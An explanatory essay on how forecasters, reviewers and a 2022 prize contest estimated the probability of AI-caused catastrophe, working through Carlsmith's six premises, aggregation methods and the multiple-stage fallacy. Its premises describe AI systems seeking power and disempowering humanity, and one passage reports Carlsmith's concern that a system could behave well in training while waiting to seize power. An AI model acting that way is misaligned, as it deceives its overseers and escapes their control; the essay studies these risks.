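# Forecasting contests and tournaments on AI catastrophe, premise by premise

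## The six-premise argument and the probability terms used to test it

Forecasting exercises on AI catastrophe ask people to put a percentage on the chance that advanced AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity by some date. Several held since 2021 take their questions, or at least their method, from Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (April 2021). Carlsmith split the claim that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities to reach about 5%. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment finished putting the same premises to a panel of superforecasters, people with top records of accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith reported that the panel's figure was 1%.

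Splitting the question into premises can show where a gap like that comes from. Two people whose overall estimates differ fivefold might agree on four premises and disagree on the other two, so they would know what to argue about. Carlsmith gave this as his main reason for using numbers. He did not think his premises were precise enough for a prediction market, and he asked readers to treat the figures as tentative.

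Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford and in early 2019 joined the full-time staff of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving (Forethought, *Joe Carlsmith*). The organisation was then setting up a "Worldview Investigations" team to examine and write down the beliefs behind its choice of causes, especially those about AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith recalls that the team wanted its reasoning to be clear enough that a thoughtful outsider who did not trust the staff could follow it and either come to agree or tell them where it went wrong.

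### The six premises

The premises are about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, named for three properties. *Advanced* capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. *Planning* means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. *Strategic* awareness means that this model represents the effects of gaining or keeping power over people with reasonable accuracy.

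| Premise | Claim, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's 2021 value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
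| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith acknowledges that he supports some of his probabilities better than others. The 65% for timelines rests on his own forecast of AI progress, which the report does not argue for, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. Most of his 20% doubt about incentives comes from the possibility that collections of specialised systems could do most of the work people want done without planning or strategic awareness, even collectively.

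He found the premise about alignment difficulty the hardest to assess. He thought it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power on any possible input. But under the premise, a system only has to behave well on the inputs it would actually receive once deployed, and developers have some control over those. Developers also have reasons not to release a system they distrust, and ordinary testing should catch many problems unless the system is actively hiding them. He assigned the premise a probability of 40%.

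The trillion-dollar damage threshold in the fourth premise equals roughly six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith gave this premise a probability of 65% rather than something higher, in large part because he expected smaller accidents to come first and serve as warnings. He gave 40% to the much bigger step from that level of damage to the loss of all human control.

The last premise differs from the others because it involves a value judgement. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. Extinction would count, and a world in which people survive without any say in what happens could count too. Whether disempowerment meets the definition depends partly on how good a future the AI systems would create, so a forecaster could agree with Carlsmith about every event in the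 argument and still give this premise a low probability.

The product, 5.1%, is the probability that all six premises hold. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to get the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. He excludes harm that people might do with AI on purpose.

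Carlsmith also tried pessimistic and optimistic values for every premise, and the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. The superforecasters' 1% is therefore well inside the range he tested, and at the bottom of the range for his central estimate. But his 5% figure was out of date by the time they gave their final answers. In May 2022 he added a note to the report raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without new values for the separate premises. The superforecasters' 1% is at most a tenth of that. By November 2025, when he was leaving for the AI developer Anthropic, he was writing of a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys humanity's future, this time with no end date.

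### Why each value assumes the earlier ones

Multiplying works only if each probability after the first is conditional, meaning that the forecaster gives it on the assumption that all the earlier premises have turned out true. With a vertical bar standing for "given", the rule is:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5)

An invented example shows what goes wrong otherwise. In 100 equally likely futures where the first three premises hold, AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage in 20, and in 10 of those 20 they go on to disempower humanity. Disempowerment never happens without the damage. The probability of disempowerment is therefore 10%, which is the 20% chance of the damage times the 50% chance of disempowerment given the damage. A forecaster who reaches the fifth premise and estimates the chance of disempowerment without assuming the damage will also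 get 10%, so the mistake is easy to miss. Multiplying that 10% by the 20% chance of the damage counts the unlikelihood of the damage twice and gives 2%, which is five times too low.

Avoiding this takes some imagination, because forecasters must judge the later premises in worlds they may think improbable. To estimate the fourth premise, someone who doubts that alignment is hard must assume that it is hard and consider what else would then be different. Carlsmith does this explicitly when he says that the probability of serious failures "goes up a lot" once he assumes that incentives are strong and alignment is hard.

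The premises also share foundations. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the leading arguments for the third and fourth both appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for so many different goals that a wide range of agents will pursue it. Thorstad thinks none of the existing defences establishes this in the strong form the argument needs. A reader who agrees with him will mark down both premises, though having assumed the third true for the sake of the fourth, that reader should be careful not to apply the whole discount again. (Thorstad restates the six premises as unconditional claims, and says so. That is harmless for examining an argument, but it would not do for multiplying.)

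In an appendix, Carlsmith roughly checks his own consistency using a shorter version of the argument. He drops the incentives premise, merges the last three premises into one, and gives the resulting three premises 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. Alignment difficulty falls from 40% to 35% because it no longer assumes strong incentives, without which a flawed system is less likely to look worth deploying. If the probability is 40% in the four-fifths of cases where incentives are strong, and 35% overall, it must be 15% in the rest. Carlsmith admits that he was used to thinking in six steps by then, which weakens the check. Agreement between the two versions also does not settle whether long chains of premises push people towards low answers (the alleged "multiple-stage fallacy").

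### Superforecasters

The label "superforecaster" comes from a forecasting tournament run in the early 2010s by IARPA, the research agency of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence. According to *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events, and the organisers scored them with the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how the project picked out the most accurate 2% of its volunteers each year and called them superforecasters.

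*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that those people stayed accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions and a wide range of topics. If they had merely been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average once the group had selected them. Their continued accuracy is therefore good evidence of a real skill that carries over from subject to subject.

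It is unclear whether forecasting skill carries over from months to decades. The tournament's questions covered periods of a few weeks to several months, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021). Forecasters on that schedule quickly find out which habits work. Nobody has a comparable track record on questions about 2070 or 2100, or will have one in time for it to be useful.

Scoring adds another difficulty, because it barely distinguishes between low forecasts when an event fails to happen. A forecast of 5% then scores 0.0025 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001. Forecasts of 60% and 70% for an event that does happen score 0.16 and 0.09, a difference about thirty times as large. Good judgement on questions with middling probabilities therefore decides who ranks highest, and a high rank is only weak evidence that someone can tell a 1% risk from a 5% one, which is the difference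 between the panel's estimate and Carlsmith's.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and domain experts about long-run risks. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 shorter-term questions were known. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters underestimated it more. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they gave a 7.2% probability to the result that language models reached on MMLU, an exam across many academic subjects, while the experts gave it 25%.

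Good Judgment's superforecasters put the timelines premise at 80%, above Carlsmith's own value, so the same explanation does not fit the panel's 1%. Their low total comes from the last three premises, on which no short-term question has yet tested anyone. Carlsmith lowered his estimate somewhat in response to the panel, but said he remained unsure how far to defer to its numbers on long-term questions when the written arguments had not persuaded him.

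### Combining many forecasts into one

A panel's estimate also depends on the method used to combine its members' estimates. Suppose five people put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 50%.

- The median, the middle value when the forecasts are in order, is 1%.
- The mean, their sum divided by five, is 12.3%.
- The geometric mean of odds is 2.2%. To get it, turn each probability into odds (1 to 999, 1 to 199, 1 to 99, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1), multiply the five right-hand numbers together, and take the fifth root. The result is odds of about 1 to 44.6, or 2.2%.

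So the same five people's estimates combine to a risk of 1%, 2% or 12%, depending on the formula. Each formula is sensitive to different members of the group. If the most worried person moves from 50% to 90%, the mean rises to 20.3% and the geometric mean of odds to 3.4%, while the median does not change. If instead the most sceptical person moves from 0.1% to 0.001%, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 0.9%.

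The mean suits someone who thinks any of the five estimates might be right and has no idea which. A move from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 is a serious change of opinion, and it shifts the geometric mean of odds much more than the mean. However, one careless, tiny number can drag the geometric mean down for the whole group. The median, which Good Judgment used for its 1% figure, is safe against a single wild answer in either direction, but it doesn't show how strongly the people at the ends disagree, which is often the most interesting thing about a group's views on AI risk.

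Medians cause a further problem when an argument has several premises, because the product of the premise medians can differ widely from the median probability for the whole argument. Suppose Ana gives two premises 80% and 10%, Ben gives them 10% and 80%, and Cleo gives both 10%. Their probabilities for the whole are 8%, 8% and 1%, so the median is 8%. But the median for each premise is 10%, and those multiply to 1%. If Cleo changes her answers to 80% for both premises, the premise medians rise to 80% each and multiply to 64%, while the median for the whole is still 8%. Cleo's answers are the premise medians in both cases because Ana and Ben doubt different premises. Taking the median of each premise separately ignores which answers came from the same forecaster.

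Means generally have the same defect, but the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves (not of the odds) does not. With Cleo's first answers, it is 20% for each premise and 4% for the whole, whichever way the whole is calculated.

The superforecasters' six premise medians multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for the whole argument. Part of the gap may arise because a product of medians can differ from the median of the products, and part may come from panel members whose overall number was not the product of their own premises. Carlsmith's original estimate is five times the panel's overall figure and about twenty-five times the product of its premise medians.

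## The invited reviews of the report and the objection to multiplying premises

Open Philanthropy invited outside reviewers to comment on a draft of Carlsmith's report and sent them all the same form. Twelve let the organisation publish their answers, two of them anonymously. Four of the twelve were philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Wallace and Thorstad, the critic of instrumental convergence. Others, including Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares, had worked on risks from AI.

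Garfinkel's completed copy of the form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, contains the full wording. Reviewers first summarised the argument and said whether it convinced them. For each of the six premises, they then commented on Carlsmith's reasons and gave a rough probability. Each premise after the first was worded as conditional on the earlier ones. A footnote explained that calling an event less than 10% likely means you would rather have a chance to win $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on a particular face than if the event happens. At the end, reviewers saw Carlsmith's six probabilities again and gave an overall probability of catastrophe from scenarios where all six premises hold.

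They therefore knew his numbers before settling on theirs, which may have pulled some of their estimates towards his. Four of the eleven who gave the incentives premise a value chose exactly his 80%, though 80% is a common choice anyway.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
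| Anonymous computer scientist | >99% | 50% | none given | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
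| *Carlsmith, for comparison* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | skipped | 95% | 95% for the last three together | | | >77% |

The reviewers' overall estimates range from 1 in 5 million to more than 3 in 4, with a median just under 3%. Some reviewers did not follow the chain of premises. Soares used the three-premise version from Carlsmith's appendix, so his 95% for alignment difficulty is conditional only on the systems being possible. Kokotajlo's six values multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall. The anonymous computer scientist may have misread the last premise.

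Leaving out Thorstad and the anonymous computer scientist, reviewers disagreed about equally on four premises, with estimates from 10% to 90% for timelines, 15% to 95% for alignment difficulty, 10% to 95% for high-impact failures and 20% to 95% for disempowerment. They differed less about incentives and about whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, where none of them went below 50%. Including Thorstad's tiny values makes alignment difficulty and disempowerment look like the most disputed premises by far.

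The premise values do show disagreements that don't appear in the totals. Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both gave a total of 2%, but Wallace thought it unlikely that anyone could build such systems by 2070 and very likely that they would do great damage if the earlier premises held. The engineer thought almost the reverse, so an argument that changed one reviewer's mind might not change the other's.

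However, a single premise seldom explains the gap between a sceptic and a worried reviewer. The product of Kokotajlo's values is about 108 times the product of Garfinkel's. The ratios for the individual premises are 2.6, 1.1, 5, 1.8, 3.2 and 1.3. Alignment difficulty contributes most, but if the two reviewers agreed on it, their products would still differ by a factor of more than 20.

Garfinkel thought that developers who consistently penalised violent or coercive behaviour in training would be unlikely to end up with a system that tries to conquer the world. Such a system would be very different from a helpful personal assistant, for example, and he expected the stages in between to look alarming enough for someone to notice. He wasn't sure whether an AI that kills everyone is a natural failure, like a plane crash, or an unnatural one, like exploding trousers. Carlsmith replied that he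 worried more about good behaviour that had bad reasons behind it. A system might behave well in training because it is waiting for a chance to take power, and training would then reinforce that reasoning. He called this a fairly specific story, and said he would feel much better if he knew it would never happen. These reasons are more useful for understanding the dispute than the two estimates, 15% and 40%.

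Garfinkel also had trouble separating the fourth and fifth premises. A trillion dollars of damage could mean a financial crash, a pandemic or an expensive bad policy, and these have very different implications for whether humanity then loses control. He would have preferred to skip the fourth premise and estimate disempowerment directly.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Kokotajlo and Soares worried more generally that multiplying the probabilities of many premises produces estimates that are too low, whatever the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares then ran, had named this the "multiple-stage fallacy" in 2016. He described three mistakes that tend to occur together.

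If a forecaster gives each of six premises 80%, which sounds like broad agreement with all of them, the product is 0.8⁶, or 26%. With three premises at 80%, it would be 51%. Someone who thinks the whole argument is 80% likely has to average more than 96% on each of six premises, but people avoid extreme values, and those who have read about overconfidence are reluctant to give numbers that high. A sceptic can also lower the product by adding more premises.

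People also fail to condition properly on the earlier steps, even when they know they should. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful, and that each of six steps towards disaster has a 95% chance of happening in a careless world and a 65% chance in a careful one. The first step is then 80% likely. A forecaster who also gives each later step 80% gets 26% for all six, but the correct answer is 41%, because each step that happens is evidence that the world is careless. If the first five steps have happened, the sixth is 91% likely. Yudkowsky thinks people don't revise their beliefs nearly this much when they only imagine having been surprised.

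In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares argued that few systems would be able to cause a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so if the fourth premise holds, the fifth probably does too. In his replies, Carlsmith wrote that he was sympathetic and had been thinking of revising the fifth premise to reflect a closer connection between the two.

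The third mistake is to overlook routes to the outcome that skip a step. This is less of a problem for Carlsmith's chain than it may seem. In the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he pointed out that almost any story of catastrophe from power-seeking AI implies the last three premises, and that the first is easy to satisfy. The remaining routes are those where incentives are weak, or where alignment is easy and people fail at it anyway. He doubted that these made up more than half of the risk. If he is right, correcting for them could at most double his 5%.

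Yudkowsky's example was Donald Trump's first campaign. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages between Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and concluded that his overall chance was about 2%. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets had him at 74%. One bad forecast cannot show that a method is biased, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The wiki entry *multiple stage fallacy*, which calls the fallacy "purported", allows that a low figure may have been reasonable in August 2015. The estimates for the last two stages are stronger evidence of a mistake, because Silver seems not to have asked what kind of candidate would have passed the first four.

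Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) an egregious case of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had looked for alternative routes and found none nearly as likely. He wanted to see more cases, and whether the method had been useful in them, before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter who had forecast for the Good Judgment Project remembered the top forecasters using it all the time. Another forecaster, commenting on Carlsmith's draft report, thought it worked in geopolitics because people are too quick to expect a war after a border incident, and going through the steps lowers their estimates. The longest chain this forecaster could remember using had four steps.

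### Whether catastrophe or survival needs more to go right

Soares made the most general version of the objection, which is that a person who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, or about 1.5% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it mostly reflected the method.

He also tested the effect on himself. His probabilities for three premises, 85%, 95% and 95%, multiply to 77%. For six premises, he wrote down 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% without much thought, and got 69%. Doubling the number of premises lowered his total, as he had predicted, but only by eight points. The effect would have to be much stronger in Carlsmith to explain the gap between 5% and 77%, and most of that gap must come from what the two men believe about AI.

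Soares's deeper objection was to treating catastrophe, rather than survival, as the outcome that requires several conditions to hold. In Carlsmith's version, catastrophe requires six things to happen, and humanity is safe if any one of them fails. Soares thought it at least as natural to list the conditions for survival instead. To survive until 2070, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and handles it competently. Someone could cautiously give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% (Soares said these were not his own numbers). The chance of survival would then be only 22.5%, so the same modest uncertainty would make catastrophe the likely outcome.

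Carlsmith found this helpful but did not accept that survival needs all three conditions. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity had an even chance of surviving in the futures that lack at least one condition, the overall probability of survival would rise from 22.5% to 61%. Soares's argument therefore leaves out routes to the outcome, which is the weakness Yudkowsky complained of in other people's chains of premises.

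Eli Lifland, a forecaster who put the risk at 30%, had a related objection. He thought the report should have asked how the world reaches a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely, rather than how it avoids a catastrophe. He compared this to a board game, where good players aim for a position from which they expect to win. A safe position might be one where the leading developers have agreed to slow down and weaker AI systems help police dangerous ones. He argued that without a picture of that position, readers tend to ask whether a particular system will take over and forget how many developers there may be. If 20 developers each independently had a 5% chance of releasing a system that takes over, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would do so.

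Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a point where nobody deploys such systems. But he thought forecasting "win states" in general would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing well-behaved AI, or disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that a state can be stable enough to rule out obvious catastrophes without being anywhere near ideal.

### Carlsmith's defence of splitting the question

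Carlsmith had anticipated some of this in the report. His main defence was that a direct estimate, one number for the whole outcome, can go wrong too, because the person making it can overlook how many separate things have to be true. In his replies to Soares he gave the example of predicting that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone who judges that as a single story, without noticing the separate unlikely events in it, will give it too high a probability. Some claims really do require many things, and in his view the skill lies in finding the divisions that a claim actually has. If a common cause links several steps, it should become a premise itself. He suggested as possible common causes rapid AI progress, general incompetence in society, and "Eliezer is right about stuff".

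In the report's appendix, Carlsmith restates the argument with three premises and also gives positive versions, in which each premise is a way for things to go well. The shorter positive version negates the three premises, so the 65% chance that someone can build the systems by 2070 becomes a 35% chance that nobody can, and the result is about a 95% chance of safety.

Soares objected that the positive versions make the same argument in reverse, since humanity still needs only one of the three to turn out in its favor. That is correct, but Carlsmith had meant the positive versions to deal with a different bias. Some readers feel that doubting is more respectable than believing, and give low probabilities to whatever claims they see. If they did that with the positive versions, their estimate of the probability of catastrophe would go up. The appendix does not include the list Soares wanted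 of everything that has to go right.

### What experiments show about splitting a question

Psychologists have found that people's answers depend on how a question divides up the possibilities. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), reported that people give a hypothesis a higher probability when the description lists specific ways it could be true, and a lower one when the description lists ways the alternative could be true. Researchers found the same pattern when they gave a fictional missing-person case to 32 men who had experience planning searches. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it.

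This bears on Carlsmith's chain because the failure of any premise is a way for catastrophe not to happen. Working through six premises is therefore a little like listing the alternatives to catastrophe, which should push estimates of it down, while listing the ways an AI could seize power should push them up. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* warns that when many routes are listed, slight overestimates of each can add up to make almost anything look likely. These experiments give Soares good reason to think that the framing matters, but they can't show which framing is more accurate.

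The effect also depends on which examples are listed. When researchers asked about a businessman trading with "a European country" and listed some countries for one group, typical examples didn't change the probability people gave, and untypical ones *lowered* it.

Work on whether splitting a question improves accuracy has mostly concerned quantities. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) studied estimates that people build by multiplying several smaller ones. When they reanalysed two earlier studies, they found that splitting the question improved accuracy on nine problems where the true value was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but not on six others. In their own experiments, where 280 people made 1,078 estimates on 10 problems, splitting again helped when the value was extreme and uncertain.

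This mildly supports Carlsmith's approach, since a small probability of human extinction is uncertain and may be extreme. The support is only mild because errors in estimating the parts of a large quantity can go in either direction and may cancel. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, which includes Carlsmith's report among its examples, looks for evidence that decomposition improves forecasts of events and finds little.

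MacGregor warns in a later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, that multiplying is especially sensitive to errors in the same direction. If a forecaster puts three of six premises a tenth too high and three a tenth too low, the product is only 3% too low. If all six are a tenth too low, the product is 47% too low. A habit of avoiding numbers near 100% would produce errors of this second kind.

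## The Future Fund's prize for changing its probabilities, 2022

In September 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its probabilities about AI. The Fund gave away money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried had founded, and AI was one of its top priorities. Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that this interest in AI depended on several very difficult judgement calls, and that better answers might save the Fund from wasting hundreds of millions of dollars. They also wanted to test a claim they sometimes heard, that experts could easily explain the errors in speculation about AI but could not be bothered to. Entrants had until 23 December.

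The Fund published its probabilities for three propositions, together with the values to which an entrant had to move them.

| Proposition | Fund's probability | Wins $500,000 | Wins $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given AGI by 2070, humanity goes extinct or drastically curtails its future potential because it loses control of AGI | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
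| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

The Fund explained AGI (artificial general intelligence) by asking readers to imagine a world where computer programs can do any job a human can, including managing companies, for $25 an hour or less. AGI would count as having arrived once AI systems transformed the world as profoundly as this would, even if people kept some jobs. An AI system that caused human extinction would also count, whatever its earlier effect on the economy.

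The probabilities were Beckstead's own and did not necessarily represent his colleagues' views. He described them as fair betting odds, with no detailed statistical model behind them. His co-organiser, Aschenbrenner, had reviewed Carlsmith's report, and Aschenbrenner's values for the last five premises multiply to 2.1%. If Beckstead had moved to that figure, the Fund would have owed a $1.5 million prize.

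The Fund also offered smaller prizes: $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the propositions and $200,000 for a standard critique of its position, even if neither moved a probability past a threshold. It said Carlsmith's report was one of the older works that would have earned the reference prize. It also promised $50,000 each to the three analyses that most informed its views, and $15,000 each to between three and ten others.

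### What it would take to move the 15%

For the first proposition, Beckstead directed entrants to Carlsmith's premises. He thought Carlsmith's probabilities were reasonable, though the overall probability was perhaps somewhat low, and wrote that he would probably change his own estimate if someone convinced him that the premises were much more or less likely. He added that the invited reviews had helped to varying degrees but would not have won large prizes.

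Because the proposition assumes AGI, it roughly corresponds to Carlsmith's chain without the timelines premise. His 2021 values for the other five premises give:

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 7.9%

The Fund's 15% is nearly twice as high. Persuading Beckstead to adopt Carlsmith's published values would have brought him almost to the 7% threshold. But Carlsmith had since raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, and Greg Colbourn, commenting on the announcement, pointed out that dividing this by 65% for timelines gives more than 15%.

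Carlsmith's catastrophe also has to happen by 2070, while the Fund's deadline applied only to AGI, and the catastrophe could come later. Eli Lifland asked whether the Fund would count as a catastrophe a future that is excellent by today's standards but has at most 1% of the value humanity could have achieved, and Beckstead answered that it would. Both differences should make the Fund's number higher than Carlsmith's. The incentives premise still matters, since the collections of specialised systems Carlsmith had in mind might meet the Fund's definition of AGI.

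Beckstead did not publish premise values of his own, but whatever the values, multiplying them limits how an entrant could change the result. Cutting any one premise by slightly more than half lowers the result from 15% to 7%. Raising it to 35% takes a factor of 2.3, which a single premise can supply only if it starts below 43%, since no probability can exceed 100%. Two of Carlsmith's five premises qualify, alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Both are at 40%, and either would have to rise to 93%. A set of five premises that multiplies to 15% leaves less room than Carlsmith's, because if two of them were at 40%, the other three would have to be almost certain.

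The largest prizes required changing the fund's probability by a factor of five, from 15% to either 3% or 75%. An entrant could reach 3% by cutting the probability of one premise to a fifth, but none of Carlsmith's premises could rise fivefold without exceeding 100%. For the product to reach 75%, the five premises would need a geometric mean of 94%.

The same imbalance appears without any premises. By Bayes's rule, evidence that is ten times more probable if a claim is true than if it is false multiplies the claim's odds by ten. Moving from 15% to above 75% takes evidence at least 17 times more probable if the claim is true. Moving from 15% to below 3% takes evidence about six times more probable if the claim is false. So on this proposition the contest was easier for sceptics to win, provided the judges were open to them.

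### The superforecaster jury

The Fund's staff were the judges, and they acknowledged that entrants might not trust people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI to admit that this was a mistake. So they asked Good Judgment to choose a panel of superforecasters. The panel would independently read some of the entries that readers had nominated or upvoted, and look for entrants who deserved a prize but had not received one. If the panel thought an entry deserved one of the largest prizes, the Fund would pay the entrant at least $200,000, with at most one such award per proposition. The panel could also recommend additional smaller prizes.

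Beckstead and colleagues admitted that superforecasters had a proven record only on shorter-term events, and described the panel as "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people". The panel was a real check on judges who refused to be persuaded, although an entrant who persuaded only the panel might receive much less than the full prize. It was less clear how jurors would apply the test of a large change in probability. A juror who started near 1%, the figure that Good Judgment's panel later gave for Carlsmith's whole argument, might admire a sceptical essay but be unable to lower their estimate by more than about one percentage point.

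### Objections from would-be entrants

Within hours of the announcement, Beckstead asked readers to suppose that the Fund would get no submissions that changed its mind, and to say what it could have done differently to get them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, had started writing a case for a higher risk but was stuck because he didn't know Beckstead's cruxes, the beliefs that would change his estimate if they changed. The two had probably read most of the same arguments, so Habryka supposed that some other belief explained their difference. Beckstead referred him to Carlsmith's premises and said it would help to explain how those probabilities should differ, or to offer a different set of propositions with probabilities attached. Entrants now knew what to write about, but not where Beckstead stood on each premise. If he already put the probability that alignment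 is difficult at 50%, for example, an essay that convinced him it was certain would have raised his overall estimate from 15% to only 30%, short of the threshold.

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist wanted to know why critical reviews had not changed the Fund's views. Beckstead relied on reports by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, which had paid outside experts to review them. Three academic economists reviewed the final version of Davidson's report on explosive economic growth, and two of them thought such growth very unlikely. nostalgebraist thought the experts who disagreed with the Fund about the most things would find it hardest to know where to start, so they might never enter the contest. Davidson replied that he had published a response to every review. He also thought nostalgebraist had made the reviews sound too negative, since reviewers of his report on AI timelines had mostly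 complained about false precision, not that his estimate was too high or too low.

Another commenter, Linch, thought that three months suited people who had already thought of or written an argument, but that if the best counterarguments didn't exist yet, finding them might take six months or a year. In that case, a disappointing contest would have been hard to interpret. Beckstead told one entrant that if the Fund learned no more than it would in a typical three months, he would take this as evidence that people hadn't needed a prize to motivate them. Yonatan Cale feared that the Fund would offer $1.5 million, see nobody refute its actual reasons because it hadn't explained them, and conclude from this that it was right.

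Thorstad, who had given the lowest overall probability of catastrophe of all Carlsmith's reviewers, asked for some judges who were less worried about AI than the typical member of effective altruism, the charitable movement to which the Fund belonged. He also suggested putting a superforecaster on the judging panel itself. The jury partly met his request, but it would see only entries that had already attracted attention. The Fund did not plan to read every entry, and one commenter recalled that half the winners of a recent Open Philanthropy contest had received almost no engagement on the forum.

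Readers' votes give some idea of how this filter might have worked. LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists 43 posts, 17 of them with negative scores, including one at −18 that argued for a small risk of catastrophe given AGI. The highest score, 373, went to a sceptical essay by Katja Grace, who already worked on AI risk. The forum's readers were willing to reward critics, though perhaps more so when they came from their own community.

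Michael Dickens objected that the large prizes rewarded only changes in probability. The Fund had said it might be focusing on the wrong aspects of AI, but an essay that proved this would not move any of the three numbers. He also thought it would be much easier to change Beckstead's estimate of the cost of solving the problem by a factor of ten than to lower a probability from 15% to 1.5%, though either would have the same effect on the value of a grant. Beckstead answered that the Fund had wanted to start with something it could communicate and judge fairly cleanly. Essays that didn't change the probabilities seem to have been eligible for the $50,000 prizes, which were for whatever most informed the Fund's overall perspective, though Dickens believed they could not win anything.

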